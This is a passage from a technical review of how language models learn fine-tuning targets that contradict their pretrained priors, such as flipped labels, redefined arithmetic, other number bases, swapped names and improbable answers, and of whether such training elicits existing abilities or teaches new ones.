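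On a harder task, models were slow to learn even labels that didn't contradict their pretraining. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) fine-tuned ALBERT (235 million parameters) and T0 (an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion) on 4 to 256 examples of textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one passage implies another. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant entailment and "no" meant its absence than when the words were swapped.

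Both models also learned far more slowly with arbitrary words, and with many such pairs they struggled to reach 60% accuracy even after 64 examples. They were slow even with "agree" and "disagree", which suit the task, and needed 256 examples to match their accuracy with "yes" and "no". Much of the delay with flipped labels therefore probably came from losing an unusually helpful pair of words, though a comparison of only the default and flipped labels would have made all of it look like resistance to contradiction.

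More recently, Bornschein and colleagues flipped the answers to Navigate, a Big-Bench Hard task in which the model reads a list of steps and turns and answers whether they lead back to the starting point. With the answers flipped, "No" means that they do. They used Gemma-2 27B to compare in-context learning, ordinary fine-tuning, and a combination of the two that fine-tunes the model on prompts containing solved examples.

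All three methods began below chance. With fewer than ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning seemed to do better than the others because it was closest to chance. Bornschein and colleagues explain that the other two methods were already solving the puzzle but had not yet learned that the labels were flipped. As the number of examples grew, in-context learning still did very poorly, while both kinds of fine-tuning did much better, and the combined method did best.

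When labels are flipped, a score well below chance is evidence that the model can do the task. If its answers to two-answer questions match 30% of the flipped labels, they match 70% of the original ones. A model that scores 50% may be unable to do the task, or it may be able to do it but follow the flipped labels only about half the time.

Bornschein and colleagues ran the flipped task only on the 27-billion-parameter model, so their results can't show how size affects learning a flip. They did compare sizes on the ordinary task, scoring each example before the model trained on it and averaging over the run:

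| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 41.2% | 65.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 65.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 65.3% | 84.8% |

The smallest model would probably start the flipped version with a much weaker prior. So even if it learned the flip as fast as the largest model, it wouldn't necessarily be as good at overriding a prior.

### Stating the flip in the prompt

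In a further test on Navigate, Bornschein and colleagues added an instruction before every question in both training and testing. They told the model that all answers were flipped and that it should give the opposite of the answer it considered right. Performance improved significantly for both kinds of fine-tuning.

The instruction gave only the rule for the labels and nothing about directions or distances, so it can't have taught the model to work out where a walk ends. At least part of the slowness without the instruction must therefore have come from discovering the rule or giving up the old answers. But the instruction was also present during testing, so the improvement doesn't show that the model would have flipped its answers without the instruction.

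Kossen and colleagues used a similar statement without changing the weights, and it had a more limited effect. It improved predictions when the prompt contained few examples, but stopped helping as more were added. This would be expected if the statement and the examples mostly convey the same information. It also suggests that the remaining uncertainty had some cause other than missing information about the rule.

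### How long a prior delays the switch

A calculation with a single parameter suggests why a strong prior can delay fine-tuning less than one might expect. Let a again be the log-odds of the old label, and suppose that training can change a directly. The model gives the old label a probability of sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and the new label the rest. The loss on the new label is log(1 + e^a). Its slope is sigmoid(a), so gradient descent lowers a at the rate

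da/dt = −sigmoid(a).

The parameter falls fastest when the model is confidently wrong. Its speed is 0.98 at a = 4, 0.5 when the labels are level, and only 0.018 at a = −4. Solving the equation gives the time needed to move from a₀ down to a₁:

t = a₀ − a₁ + e^(−a₁) − e^(−a₀).

Moving from +4 to 0 takes 4 + 1 − 0.02, or about 5.0 units of time. Going on from 0 to −4 takes 4 + 54.6 − 1, or about 57.6 more. A model that starts with no preference skips only the first 5.0 units:

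| Probability of the new label | Time from a neutral start | Time from +4 for the old label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5.0 | – |
| 60% | 0.9 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 15.2 | 1.5 |
| 98.2% (a = −4) | 57.6 | 62.6 | 1.09 |

The prior adds the same 5.0 units in every row. This delay is relatively long if the experiment ends when the model switches answers, but relatively short if it ends when the model is confident. Accuracy depends only on which label the model rates as more likely, so a plot of accuracy would show the switch but nearly none of the later learning.

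With default labels, the model in this example would already be at its goal, 62.6 units ahead of the model with flipped labels. A model with no preference would be 57.6 units behind the goal. Most of the gap between default and flipped labels therefore comes from the head start that familiar labels give, and only 5 units come from contradiction.

In the example based on the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, the same initial preference quadrupled the number of examples needed to reach −4, from 16 to 64. The difference arises because gradient descent makes its largest corrections when the model is most wrong, whereas in their formula an example has no more effect when the model is confidently wrong than when it is undecided. This may be one reason the old labels seem to have a more lasting effect on in-context learning than on fine-tuning.

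These times apply to plain gradient descent. Many researchers instead use optimizers that rescale each update according to the recent size of the gradient, such as Adafactor, which Bornschein and colleagues used. If the rescaling made *a* fall at a constant speed, both halves of the fall would take equally long, and the prior would double the time needed to reach −4. A real model also uses the same weights for many inputs, so it might learn one swap that applies to all of them or change its answers piecemeal.

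### What slow learning on a flip can show

A model must still tell favorable reviews from unfavorable ones to answer "negative" to the first and "positive" to the second. If it couldn't, it would be no more likely to answer "positive" after praise than after a complaint, and the flipped labels would not contradict anything it had learned. The default and flipped tasks would then be symmetric, apart from any overall bias toward one of the words, and the model would learn both equally slowly.

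If a model learns flipped labels more slowly than default labels, that is therefore a sign that it had relevant knowledge before training. Inferring from slow learning that the model is learning something new treats the slowness as a sign of the opposite. In Webson and Pavlick's tests, for example, ALBERT's accuracy was only slightly above chance before it saw any training examples, yet exchanging "yes" and "no" made a difference of 22.2 points after 32 examples. ALBERT must already have linked entailment with "yes" to some degree. The link may have been shallow, such as a tendency to answer "yes" when two passages share many words, so the gap doesn't prove that ALBERT understood entailment.

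If a model learns default, arbitrary and flipped labels equally slowly, it probably lacks the ability to do the classification. If it learns the default labels quickly and the other two slowly, it probably relied on the meaning of the familiar words. Only slower learning with flipped labels than with arbitrary ones points to contradiction. The extra bits of loss that contradicted labels initially incur are part of this additional delay.

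Researchers can also check whether a model still separates the classes when its accuracy is near 50%. Suppose that partway through training on flipped labels, a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.45 for every favorable review and 0.15 for every unfavorable one. It answers "positive" each time, so it is right on half of a balanced test set. But it always gives "negative" a higher probability for favorable reviews, as the flipped labels require, so it separates the classes perfectly and only needs a lower threshold for answering "negative".

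## Training on altered arithmetic

Changing an arithmetic rule changes the answers to thousands of sums, whereas flipping labels only swaps two answers. Researchers can therefore train a model on some of the sums and test whether it applies the rule to others, or to the same sums in another form, such as word problems. In their method, Misleading Fine-Tuning, Chen and colleagues trained models on false arithmetic written as bare expressions, then tested them on word problems, which the training data didn't contain.

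### Permuted digits and redefined operators

In one version, Chen and colleagues permuted the digits and marked the renamed ones with braces. One of their permutations turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3 and so on up to 9, which becomes 1, while 0 stays the same. Under this permutation, {33} × {4} means 22 × 3, which is 66, so the answer is written {77}. {42} + {14} means 31 + 93, because a written 1 stands for 9, and the total of 124 is written {235}. A model that kept to ordinary arithmetic would answer 132 and 56.

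In the other version, the digits keep their meaning and the operators change. Addition becomes a + b + k, with k set to 3, 5 or 7, and Chen and colleagues derived a subtraction to match. Under the new addition, the number that changes nothing is −k, because a + (−k) + k = a. The inverse of b is the number that takes b to −k, which is −2k − b. Subtracting b means adding its inverse:

a + (−2k − b) + k = a − b − k.

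With k = 3, 10 + 4 is 17 and 17 − 4 is 10, so subtraction still undoes addition. In the same way, multiplication becomes a × b × k, with k set to 2, 3 or 4, and division becomes a / b / k.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each training set had 3,600 examples, some in symbols and some in words such as "plus", and each model went through its set twice. The word problems came from 40 handwritten templates per operation. In one template, a farmer has some chickens and buys more, and the question is how many he has in total. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

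| Model | Permuted digits, expressions | Permuted digits, word problems | New + and −, expressions | New + and −, word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.5% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.0% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 89.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.1% | 82.1% | 92.0% | 86.5% |
| Phi-3-4B | 89.6% | 80.4% | 88.8% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 73.1% | 99.3% | 92.1% |

With permuted digits, every model except the smallest scored about 90% or more on expressions and above 80% on word problems. The models also learned the new multiplication and division, scoring at least 98.9% on expressions. The table omits word-problem scores for those two operations because the ones Chen and colleagues print are identical to the expression scores for addition and subtraction, which is probably a misprint.

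### Whether the models only translated digits

A model could pass the permuted-digit test without connecting the stories to the expressions. For any operation, it might translate the digits it reads, solve the word problem in its usual way, and translate the answer back. Chen and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They doubt that a model would spontaneously learn separate translations for input and output, but concede that the experiment can't rule it out.

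The paper uses the experiment with redefined operators to answer the objection that a model could simply translate digits. Digits keep their usual meanings in that experiment, so translating them doesn't help. The model has to recognise that buying more chickens calls for addition and giving books away calls for subtraction, because the new rule adds k to the result of an addition and subtracts k from the result of a subtraction. Since the training data contained no stories, the models must already have had some way to get from a story to an operation, and the new rule must have affected a later step.

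This is a good answer to Chen and colleagues' question of whether models abstract a problem before solving it. It is less useful for telling elicitation from teaching, because a model that translates digits and a model that computes a + b and then adds 3 both rely mostly on ordinary arithmetic learned in pretraining.

### Harder operators

Chen and colleagues also tried four rules that need more computation, with 7,200 training examples each. They tested only the two Llama models:

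| New rule | 8B, expressions | 8B, word problems | 3B, expressions | 3B, word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b means a² + b | 93.8% | 73.8% | 78.8% | 16.6% |
| a + b means a² + ab | 90.6% | 72.1% | 32.8% | 13.6% |
| a × b means ab + 5 | 99.6% | 89.5% | 94.5% | 65.7% |
| a × b means ab² | 91.2% | 80.7% | 55.9% | 21.4% |

For a² + b, the 8-billion-parameter model was 20 percentage points less accurate on word problems than on expressions, and the 3-billion-parameter model was 62 points less accurate. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning may be emergent, appearing only once a model is large enough, and described a "phase change". Two models are too few to tell a sudden change from a gradual one. Unlike in ordinary addition or multiplication, the order of the numbers also matters in every rule here except ab + 5, so the word problems for those rules required the models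 to keep track of which number came first.

The smaller model's scores on expressions are more useful for this question. Its accuracy ranged from 94.5% down to 32.8% across four rules that all contradict the pretrained prior, so contradiction alone doesn't easily explain the differences. A model that can multiply only has to add 5 to follow the third rule, ab + 5, whereas a² + ab requires a square, a product and a sum in a single answer with no written working. The 3-billion-parameter model may not have been able to do this before fine-tuning, which would make this rule one of the few cases in the study where the model had to learn something substantial. Researchers could check by giving the original model a² + ab in ordinary notation, again with no working. If it fails there too, the old meaning of "+" isn't the main obstacle. They would also need to check the starting probabilities, since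 ab + 5 is usually much closer to the ordinary answer than a² + ab is.

### Images, logic and frozen layers

The altered rules also carried over to images. Chen and colleagues first trained two models that accept both text and images to give direct answers to ordinary sums shown in images, then taught the models redefined operators using text alone. Qwen2-VL-7B's score on sums in images fell from 96.0% under the ordinary rules to 91.5% under the new ones, and LLaVa-NeXT-8B's fell from 72.6% to 57.8%. Since LLaVa-NeXT-8B also had trouble with ordinary sums in images, much of its error came from reading the image rather than from the new rule.

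A similar experiment with logic is less convincing. Chen and colleagues swapped "for all" with "there exists" and "and" with "or" in formal premises, but kept each conclusion's original label of true, false or unknown. After training on these formulas, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 68.8% on English premises with the same swaps, compared with 66.2% in the earlier test with standard logic. But a model that ignored words such as "all" and "some" would do equally well before and after the swap, because the labels didn't change.

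To find out where in the network the arithmetic rule was learned, Chen and colleagues repeated the training on Phi-3-4B with some of its 32 layers frozen, meaning that training couldn't change their weights:

| Frozen layers | Expressions | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| First 12 | 93.4% | 84.3% |
| First 27 | 77.1% | 64.8% |
| Last 12 | 95.3% | 84.0% |
| Last 17 | 94.8% | 57.4% |
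| Last 22 | 94.4% | 17.0% |
| Last 27 | 90.9% | 7.5% |

When only the first five layers could change, the model still learned the new rule for expressions but hardly ever applied it to stories. Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers apply rules and integrate them into reasoning. The early layers may instead have learned to react to the "+" sign itself, for instance by altering their output so that the unchanged later layers arrived at a + b + k. A story contains no "+" sign, so it would not trigger that reaction. The experiment doesn't decide between these explanations, but it does show that the model could reach 90.9% accuracy on false arithmetic with 27 layers of pretrained weights unchanged. That would be hard to explain unless the new rule relied heavily on the old computation.

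### Reuse despite contradiction

The arithmetic results cast doubt on the inference that training toward a target that contradicts the prior is teaching rather than elicitation. The a + b + k rule contradicts the prior on every sum, but the models learned it in two passes through a few thousand examples and then applied it to a kind of problem they hadn't trained on. The inference would classify the same training run as teaching because its target contradicts the prior, and as elicitation because the models learned it so readily.

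The transfer to word problems suggests that fine-tuning mostly elicited abilities the models already had. The models did learn that "+" now includes an extra 3, but that rule fits in a short sentence. The abilities to interpret the story, choose the operation and add the numbers all came from pretraining. Chen and colleagues got a similar result with low-rank adapters. With rank-4 adapters, the larger Llama model scored 99.8% on expressions and 94.2% on word problems, compared with 98.1% on word problems when they trained all of its weights.

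Before fine-tuning, both Llama models scored 0% on expressions and on word problems when Chen and colleagues put 12 examples of the false rule in the prompt. The researchers don't conclude that the models lacked the ability to follow the rule, since a good model might reject examples that are plainly false. Their caution is sensible, because anyone who had taken the 0% as proof that the ability was missing would then have seen it appear after light fine-tuning. Stating the rule outright in the prompt would have been a fairer test.

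The study doesn't show how quickly the models learned. Chen and colleagues report accuracy after training but no learning curves, so a model might have learned the rule after 200 examples or only near the end. They also didn't train the text models on correct sums in the same format, or on the new rule with an unfamiliar symbol in place of "+", so the results don't show how much the contradiction slowed learning. The word problems used numbers from the training range, so some may have repeated pairs that the model had already seen as expressions.

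*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that includes several of the missing controls. It uses the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 and small models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. One model trains on all the correct sums. Copies of it then train on 57 of the additions with a constant added to each answer, and the other 24 are kept for testing. Each rule has a control with no rule to learn. For a constant of 18, the control adds a separate random number between 1 and 18 to each sum. If a model gets the held-out additions right under the rule but not under the control, it is unlikely to have done so by chance or by memorising examples.

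The toolkit also has a rule in which the correction depends on the input. The answer is the sum plus 18 when the first number is at least as large as the second, and the sum plus 9 otherwise, so 5 + 3 is 26 but 3 + 5 is 17. Comparing this rule with a constant shift should show how much harder learning becomes when the correction varies. The manual describes the design but reports no results.

In the toolkit, Marques and colleagues split the 81 additions at random, so on average about 15 of the 24 test sums would have their mirror image in the training data, such as 3 + 5 for 5 + 3. Both sums have the same answer under a constant shift, but usually not in the control. A model that memorised its training sums and ignored the order of the numbers could therefore score higher under the shift than in the control without learning the rule. The test set is also so small that even a perfect score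 on its 24 sums leaves a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 100%.

### Addition in another base

Base 9 addition is more likely to require new learning than a + b + k, because the model has to carry at nine instead of ten. Take 75 + 48 in base 9. In the units column, 5 and 8 make thirteen, which is one nine and four, so the model must write 4 and carry 1. In the next column, 7, 4 and the carried 1 make twelve, which is one nine and three. The answer is 134, rather than the decimal 123.

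Here the base-9 answer is 11 more than the decimal one, but for 27 + 45 it is only 1 more. Across the 5,184 pairs of two-digit numerals that contain no 9, the most common difference is 10, which occurs in 1,620 pairs. A model that had learned to add a fixed number k to the decimal sum could therefore score no more than 31%.

A fixed shift might be easy to learn because of how models represent numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that pretrained models represent numbers partly with periodic features, which behave like hands on clocks with different numbers of positions. The hand on a two-position clock shows whether a number is odd or even. Adding 3 turns each hand by an amount that doesn't depend on the starting number, so in principle one small adjustment could turn ordinary addition into a + b + 3.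 Base 9 has no such shortcut, because the size of the correction varies with the carries.

Zhou and colleagues also found that models trained on addition from scratch used only some of these features and were less accurate. Giving a new network the pretrained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token on input, restored performance. Pretraining can therefore help a model with an arithmetic task even if the model has never seen the answers.

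Bases can differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to pretraining on human text. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models to add numbers of up to six digits in bases 10, 15 and 16, then probed them for information about remainders. The probes perfectly recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in the base-10 model, and by 3, 5 and 15 in the base-15 model. In the base-16 model they did no better than guessing. The paper's explanation is that 10 and 15 are products of two numbers with no common factor, so a network can gain by tracking each part separately, but 16 can't be split this way.

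Bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, which Wu and colleagues used in their prompted tests, all lack such a split. If that explanation is right, part of the gap between base 10 and these bases might come from the structure of the bases rather than a bias toward decimal answers. Base 6, 14 or 15 would match base 10's structure more closely. The probes measured internal features rather than accuracy, so the size of any effect on learning is unknown.

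### Fine-tuning on other bases

Pretrained models can learn addition in unfamiliar bases to high accuracy. In an early experiment, *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) fine-tuned T5, a 220-million-parameter model, on sums of 15-digit numbers. The model learned bases 2, 3 and 10 without difficulty and did slightly worse in base 19. Its success in base 3 is informative because base 3 must be rare in pretraining text and its answers usually conflict with decimal ones. The paper concludes that pretraining must help in some way other than supplying memorised sums.

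High accuracy on unseen sums doesn't show that a model has learned the carrying rule. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on several tasks, including ordinary addition, addition in base 9, and addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around to 0 at 113. When they held out test sums at random, the model reached 100% accuracy on every task. When they held out a block of neighboring sums instead, such as all pairs in which both numbers were near 50, accuracy inside the block dropped sharply on every task, even though the training set still contained more than 95% of the sums. They conclude that the model relied on similar training examples rather than on a general rule.

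The drop also occurred in ordinary addition, so a gap in a model's knowledge of base 9 isn't in itself a sign that the decimal prior is interfering. Neither is the amount of training used. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 100 passes through nearly 10,000 sums, whereas two passes through 3,600 examples were enough for a + b + k in Chen and colleagues' study. But GPT-2 is a much older and weaker model, and Hu and colleagues used the same schedule for their other tasks, so comparing the two figures reveals little about how hard base 9 is.

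Modular addition also only partly contradicts ordinary addition. Modulo 113, just under half of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 add up to 113 or more, and the remaining pairs keep their ordinary answers. A model that ignored the new rule would score about 50%, so a researcher would have to report accuracy on sums of 113 or more separately to show whether the model had learned the rule.

Researchers can test whether a model has learned the rule by using longer numbers than it saw in training, but models easily fail this test even on ordinary addition. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, found that models trained on correct sums were almost perfect on lengths they had seen, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They tried six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some considerably,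 but none removed the collapse. If a model trained on two-digit sums in base 9 fails on six-digit ones, researchers should therefore compare it with a model trained on two-digit decimal sums before blaming the new base.

Explicit instructions can help models add longer numbers than they saw in training. Hu and colleagues put the rules of addition in the prompt and trained large models to recite and apply them one step at a time. Models trained on sums of up to five digits exceeded 95% accuracy on sums of up to 12 digits. As few as 100 training samples were enough for a sufficiently capable model. The experiments used ordinary addition, but the same method would suit base 9, where only the carrying step needs to change.

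In work close to training on altered arithmetic, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on a single base-7 addition problem. They gave the model the sum 6454502 + 1214210 with detailed instructions for carrying at seven, and rewarded only the correct final answer, 11002012. Success on that sum rose suddenly, and at about the same point the model began to solve roughly 7% of 128 unseen seven-digit sums. When training continued too long, performance on the unseen sums declined while accuracy on the training sum stayed perfect.

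The prompt spelled out the carrying rule, and the training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at a procedure it could already sometimes carry out. Cai and colleagues instead describe the model as initially unable to do the task and credit the training with giving it a grasp of the procedure. But their method compares several attempts at the problem and strengthens those that score above the average, so if every attempt fails, there is nothing to strengthen. The model must therefore have reached the right answer at least occasionally, and a seven-digit sum is very hard to get right by luck. By Li and Liu's criterion, the training would count as elicitation, even though the base was unfamiliar.

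### Errors that match base 10

Wrong answers can show whether a model has fallen back on decimal addition. For 75 + 48 in base 9, the possible answers separate a complete return to decimal addition from a partial one:

| Answer to 75 + 48 in base 9 | Units column carries at | Tens column carries at |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | Ten | Ten |
| 124 | Nine | Ten |
| 133 | Ten | Nine |
| 134 (correct) | Nine | Nine |

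The two partial errors need a comparison with ordinary addition, because each differs from the correct answer in only one digit. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that such errors are common even in ordinary addition. When Llama 3 8B added several numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit, and most were exact multiples of 10. An answer of 124 might therefore mean that the model carried at ten in the tens column, or only that it got one digit wrong. A model trained on decimal sums in the same format would show how often single-digit errors occur without the altered rule. An answer of 123 is stronger evidence of reversion, because it has two wrong digits and both match the decimal sum.

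Some wrong answers in a new base don't resemble decimal addition. Before training, the model that Cai and colleagues used answered 3304461 + 1555230 in base 7 with 1355266. The correct answer is 5163021, and the decimal sum is 4859691. The model's written working contained faulty additions and carries, and its final answer didn't match the digits it had worked out. Counting every wrong answer as a return to the pretrained prior would have misclassified these procedural errors as decimal addition.

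## Training on reversed conventions and improbable answers

Models also acquire habits from pretraining that are unrelated to arithmetic. They assign higher probability to functions called by their usual names, sentences written forwards, and answers that are common words or round numbers. Fine-tuning overcomes some of these habits almost completely and barely changes others, and how strongly the targets contradict pretraining doesn't explain the difference well.

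### Swapped names in Python

Python programmers can reassign the names of built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, "print" returns the length of a list and "len" writes text to the screen. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, placed lines like this before 1,000 functions from GitHub. They then compared the probabilities that language models gave to each function's original body, which ignored the swap, and to a version that respected it. Guessing would have been right half the time, but every model they scored this way gave the original a higher probability every time. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, larger models favored it more strongly.

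The prompt stated the new meanings and the models' weights didn't change, as in Thimmaiah and colleagues' tests of swapped operators. The closest evidence on fine-tuning is that versions of Salesforce's CodeGen with extra training on Python alone did worse than the multi-language versions they came from. Ordinary Python nearly always uses the ordinary names, so this training probably strengthened the models' habit of using them.

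Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on a related skill. One model altered a program, and another had to find an input on which the two versions behaved differently. Training to find these inputs raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on swapped names from 1.65% to 5.35%, but GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 2.80% to 2.50%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 94% on a tenth of the test set.

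A mistake in the 2025 study suggests that such small gains mean little. A bug in the checking software let faulty program pairs into an earlier training set, and the GPT-4.1-nano model trained on them scored 7.40%, higher than the one trained on correct pairs. The researchers don't count this as a real improvement, because the same model had become worse at detecting security flaws. As with flipped labels, a model that starts far below chance can score higher just by becoming less confident in its old answers. Neither study trained models directly on swapped names, so neither shows how many examples a model would need to learn the swap.

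### Reversed words and digits

Reversing every sentence is a more drastic change, but models still seem to perform well on many tasks after it. In *Oolong*, Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on standard language tasks after altering all the text in one consistent way. They also swapped the vocabulary, giving each word another word's internal vector. For comparison, they replaced the word vectors with random ones. In a second set of runs, they first trained the model on 15 million tokens of altered text, about 0.45% of the amount used in pretraining.

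In each cell below, the first score is for fine-tuning alone and the second is for fine-tuning after the extra text. The grammar scores are correlations, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Text | Sentiment of film reviews | Entailment (three labels) | Whether a sentence is grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 94%, 94% | 88%, 88% | 0.58, 0.59 |
| Reversed word order | 91%, 93% | 85%, 86% | 0.01, 0.35 |
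| Random word order | 86%, 88% | 82%, 82% | 0.04, 0.22 |
| Swapped vocabulary | 75%, 85% | 50%, 72% | 0.00, 0.02 |
| Random word vectors | 79%, 85% | 53%, 73% | 0.00, 0.06 |

On sentiment and entailment, the model almost recovered from the reversal. But it did nearly as well when the words were in random order, so it could have judged most of these examples from the words alone, without learning to read backwards. On grammar, which does depend on word order, reversal reduced the model to guessing, and it regained only part of its former score even after the extra text. Testing only on film reviews would have wrongly suggested that fine-tuning can teach reversed English from very little data.

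The swapped vocabulary was much harder to learn, but it isn't clear that this was because it contradicted what the model learned in pretraining. After the extra text, the model scored about the same with swapped vectors, which carry the meaning of the wrong word, as with random vectors, which carry no meaning. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from relearning tens of thousands of words, whereas flipped sentiment labels require a model to exchange only two.

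Reversed digits help separate how hard a convention is from how unfamiliar it is. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) describes small networks that learned addition from scratch. Some wrote the units digit first, so that 58 + 67 gives 521 instead of 125. The networks that reversed the digits needed considerably less data, and their accuracy rose abruptly between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Each digit in the reversed format depends only on one column and a carry, while the first digit in the usual format can depend on every column.

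Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Number Cookbook*, also found that reversed digits helped models trained from scratch. Padding numbers with zeros helped about as much, so they attribute most of the benefit to lining up the digits rather than to easier calculation. In the pretrained model Llama-3.1-8B, however, changing the number format during fine-tuning substantially reduced performance, while fine-tuning on ordinary numbers improved many of its skills within 800 steps.

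If a convention is easier for a new network but harms a pretrained one, that is good evidence that what the model learned in pretraining interferes. The interference may come from something other than a preference for writing the largest digit first. Llama 3 reads up to three digits as a single token, so reversing 125 replaces one familiar token with another, 521. For the model, this may be more like swapping the meanings of words than reversing the order of a sentence.

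### How long an old habit lasts

Fine-tuning can suppress a behavior long before it degrades the internal representations that support it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on English and French passages, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before that point, but relearned it much less readily afterward. They found a similar pattern for indentation and string formatting in Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code models, but only in limited cases.

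In further experiments with an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, η. The time needed to suppress a habit was proportional to 1/η, while the time needed to lose the underlying representation was proportional to 1/η². They attribute the difference to whether successive updates push a weight in the same direction. Their optimizer, Adam, makes each update roughly η in size, so t updates in the same direction move a weight about ηt, while t updates in random directions partly cancel and move it only about η√t. Covering a fixed distance therefore takes a time proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second.

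On this account, halving the learning rate doubles the time until the old habit disappears from the output but quadruples the time until the model loses the representation behind it. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate would leave a longer period in which the habit could easily return. However, the experiments removed options from the training data without adding contradictory ones, so this scaling may not hold for a reversed convention.

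### Improbable answers

Training can also work against a model's prior when the rule itself is perfectly ordinary. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B three simple tasks whose correct answers are often unlikely strings:

- In counting, the model sees a row of identical letters and must say how many there are.
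- In the shift cipher, it decodes a word by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.
- In the acronym task, it joins the first letters of a list of words.

The model did much better when the correct answer was common. It often counted correctly when the number of letters was a multiple of ten, but scored 0% on most other lengths. In one cipher, it correctly decoded the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l one at a time, then answered "infield" instead of "infidel".

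Zhang and colleagues tried to correct this in two ways. The first was to add the words "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. The second was to fine-tune the model with low-rank adapters, on 2,000 to 8,000 sequences for 50 epochs, in either all of its layers or just one:

| Version of the model | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
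| Original, with the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned in all layers | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuned in the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Fine-tuning one of the earlier layers worked better than fine-tuning all layers, especially on counting, where Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result of full fine-tuning to overfitting. Reporting only the best layer slightly inflates the single-layer scores, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 35-point lead.

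#### Keeping the validation answers out of training

None of the answers in the validation set appeared in the training set. For example, if a validation question used a row of 43 letters, the model had never trained on a row of 43. If it had, it might have learned to connect some incidental feature of the question with the answer "43" without counting.

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations. The probes became much more accurate when the data were split randomly, but their accuracy fell to 0% when the validation answers were absent from training. They had apparently memorised links between activations and particular answers, so their success on the random split was little evidence of what the model itself had learned.

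Holding out answers rules out this kind of memorisation, but fine-tuning could still have taught the model the skill itself. A model that had only just learned to join first letters could also form acronyms it had never seen. The counting results are somewhat stronger evidence of prior knowledge, because to answer "43" without training on that answer, a model must already know where 43 comes among the numbers. However, this only shows knowledge about numbers, and the model could still have learned to count more accurately during fine-tuning.

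#### Finding the prior in the layers

To find where the prior was active, Zhang and colleagues first asked the model to guess the decoded word before it saw the coded one. They recorded how it ranked the possible opening tokens and treated this ranking as its prior. Next, they gave it the real ciphers and used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer's activations. This produced a provisional ranking of the answers at each of the 32 layers. For each of the 10,000 words, they then calculated the correlation between each layer's ranking and the prior.

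Most layers had a significant correlation on either every question or none. The other two tasks gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the prior and the correct answer may be separable inside the network. But a correlation shows only where the prior is visible, not which layer causes the mistake. The researchers also tried to remove the prior by deleting the activation direction associated with common tokens. This left accuracy at 19.8% on counting and 6.7% on acronyms.

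#### Why Zhang and colleagues call it elicitation

The training favoured answers to which the model assigned low probability, but it didn't require a new way of finding them. Joining first letters is the same procedure whether the result is "CAT" or a meaningless string, and the model could often do it when the result was a common word. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that fine-tuning stopped the prior from overriding a correct answer the model could already work out.

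The paper's best evidence is the added instruction, which raised accuracy about fourfold on the first task and more than threefold on the second, even though it does not explain how to count or form acronyms. After fine-tuning, counting accuracy no longer peaked at multiples of ten and instead declined as the rows grew longer, as one would expect from a model that counts imperfectly. The instruction barely helped with the cipher, but there the model's written decoding sometimes already contained the right letters.

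For comparison, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to multiply three-digit numbers and to write a letter a given number of times. The correct answers to these tasks are all rare strings, so the prior should matter little. Fine-tuning helped significantly less, as expected if the training mainly removes interference from the prior. But multiplying three-digit numbers in one step is also much harder than joining letters, so the tasks differ in more than how much the prior matters. Comparing the gains on common and rare answers within one task would be a fairer test.

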